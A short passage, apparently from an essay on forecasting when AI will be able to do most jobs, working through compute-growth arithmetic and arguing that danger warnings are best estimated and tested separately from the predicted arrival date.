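The median date follows from the inputs. If computing power grows eightfold a year, a millionfold increase takes log(1,000,000) / log(8), or about 6.6 years, which ends in the second half of 2033. Suppose the economists vote no that December. If computing power has grown only fourfold a year, the forecaster got an input wrong, and the same mechanism now gives a date around the end of 2036. But if computing power has grown eightfold a year and AI can do only 10% of the jobs, either AI needs far more computing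 power than the forecast assumed, or something else was holding it back. The forecaster would have seen the problem at the 2030 milestone.

Forecasters who think such an AI would be dangerous should estimate the probability of that danger separately from the arrival date, and say what they expect to see within a few years of the AI's arrival. Several safe years after the AI arrived would then count against the warning, but a late arrival would count only against the predicted date.
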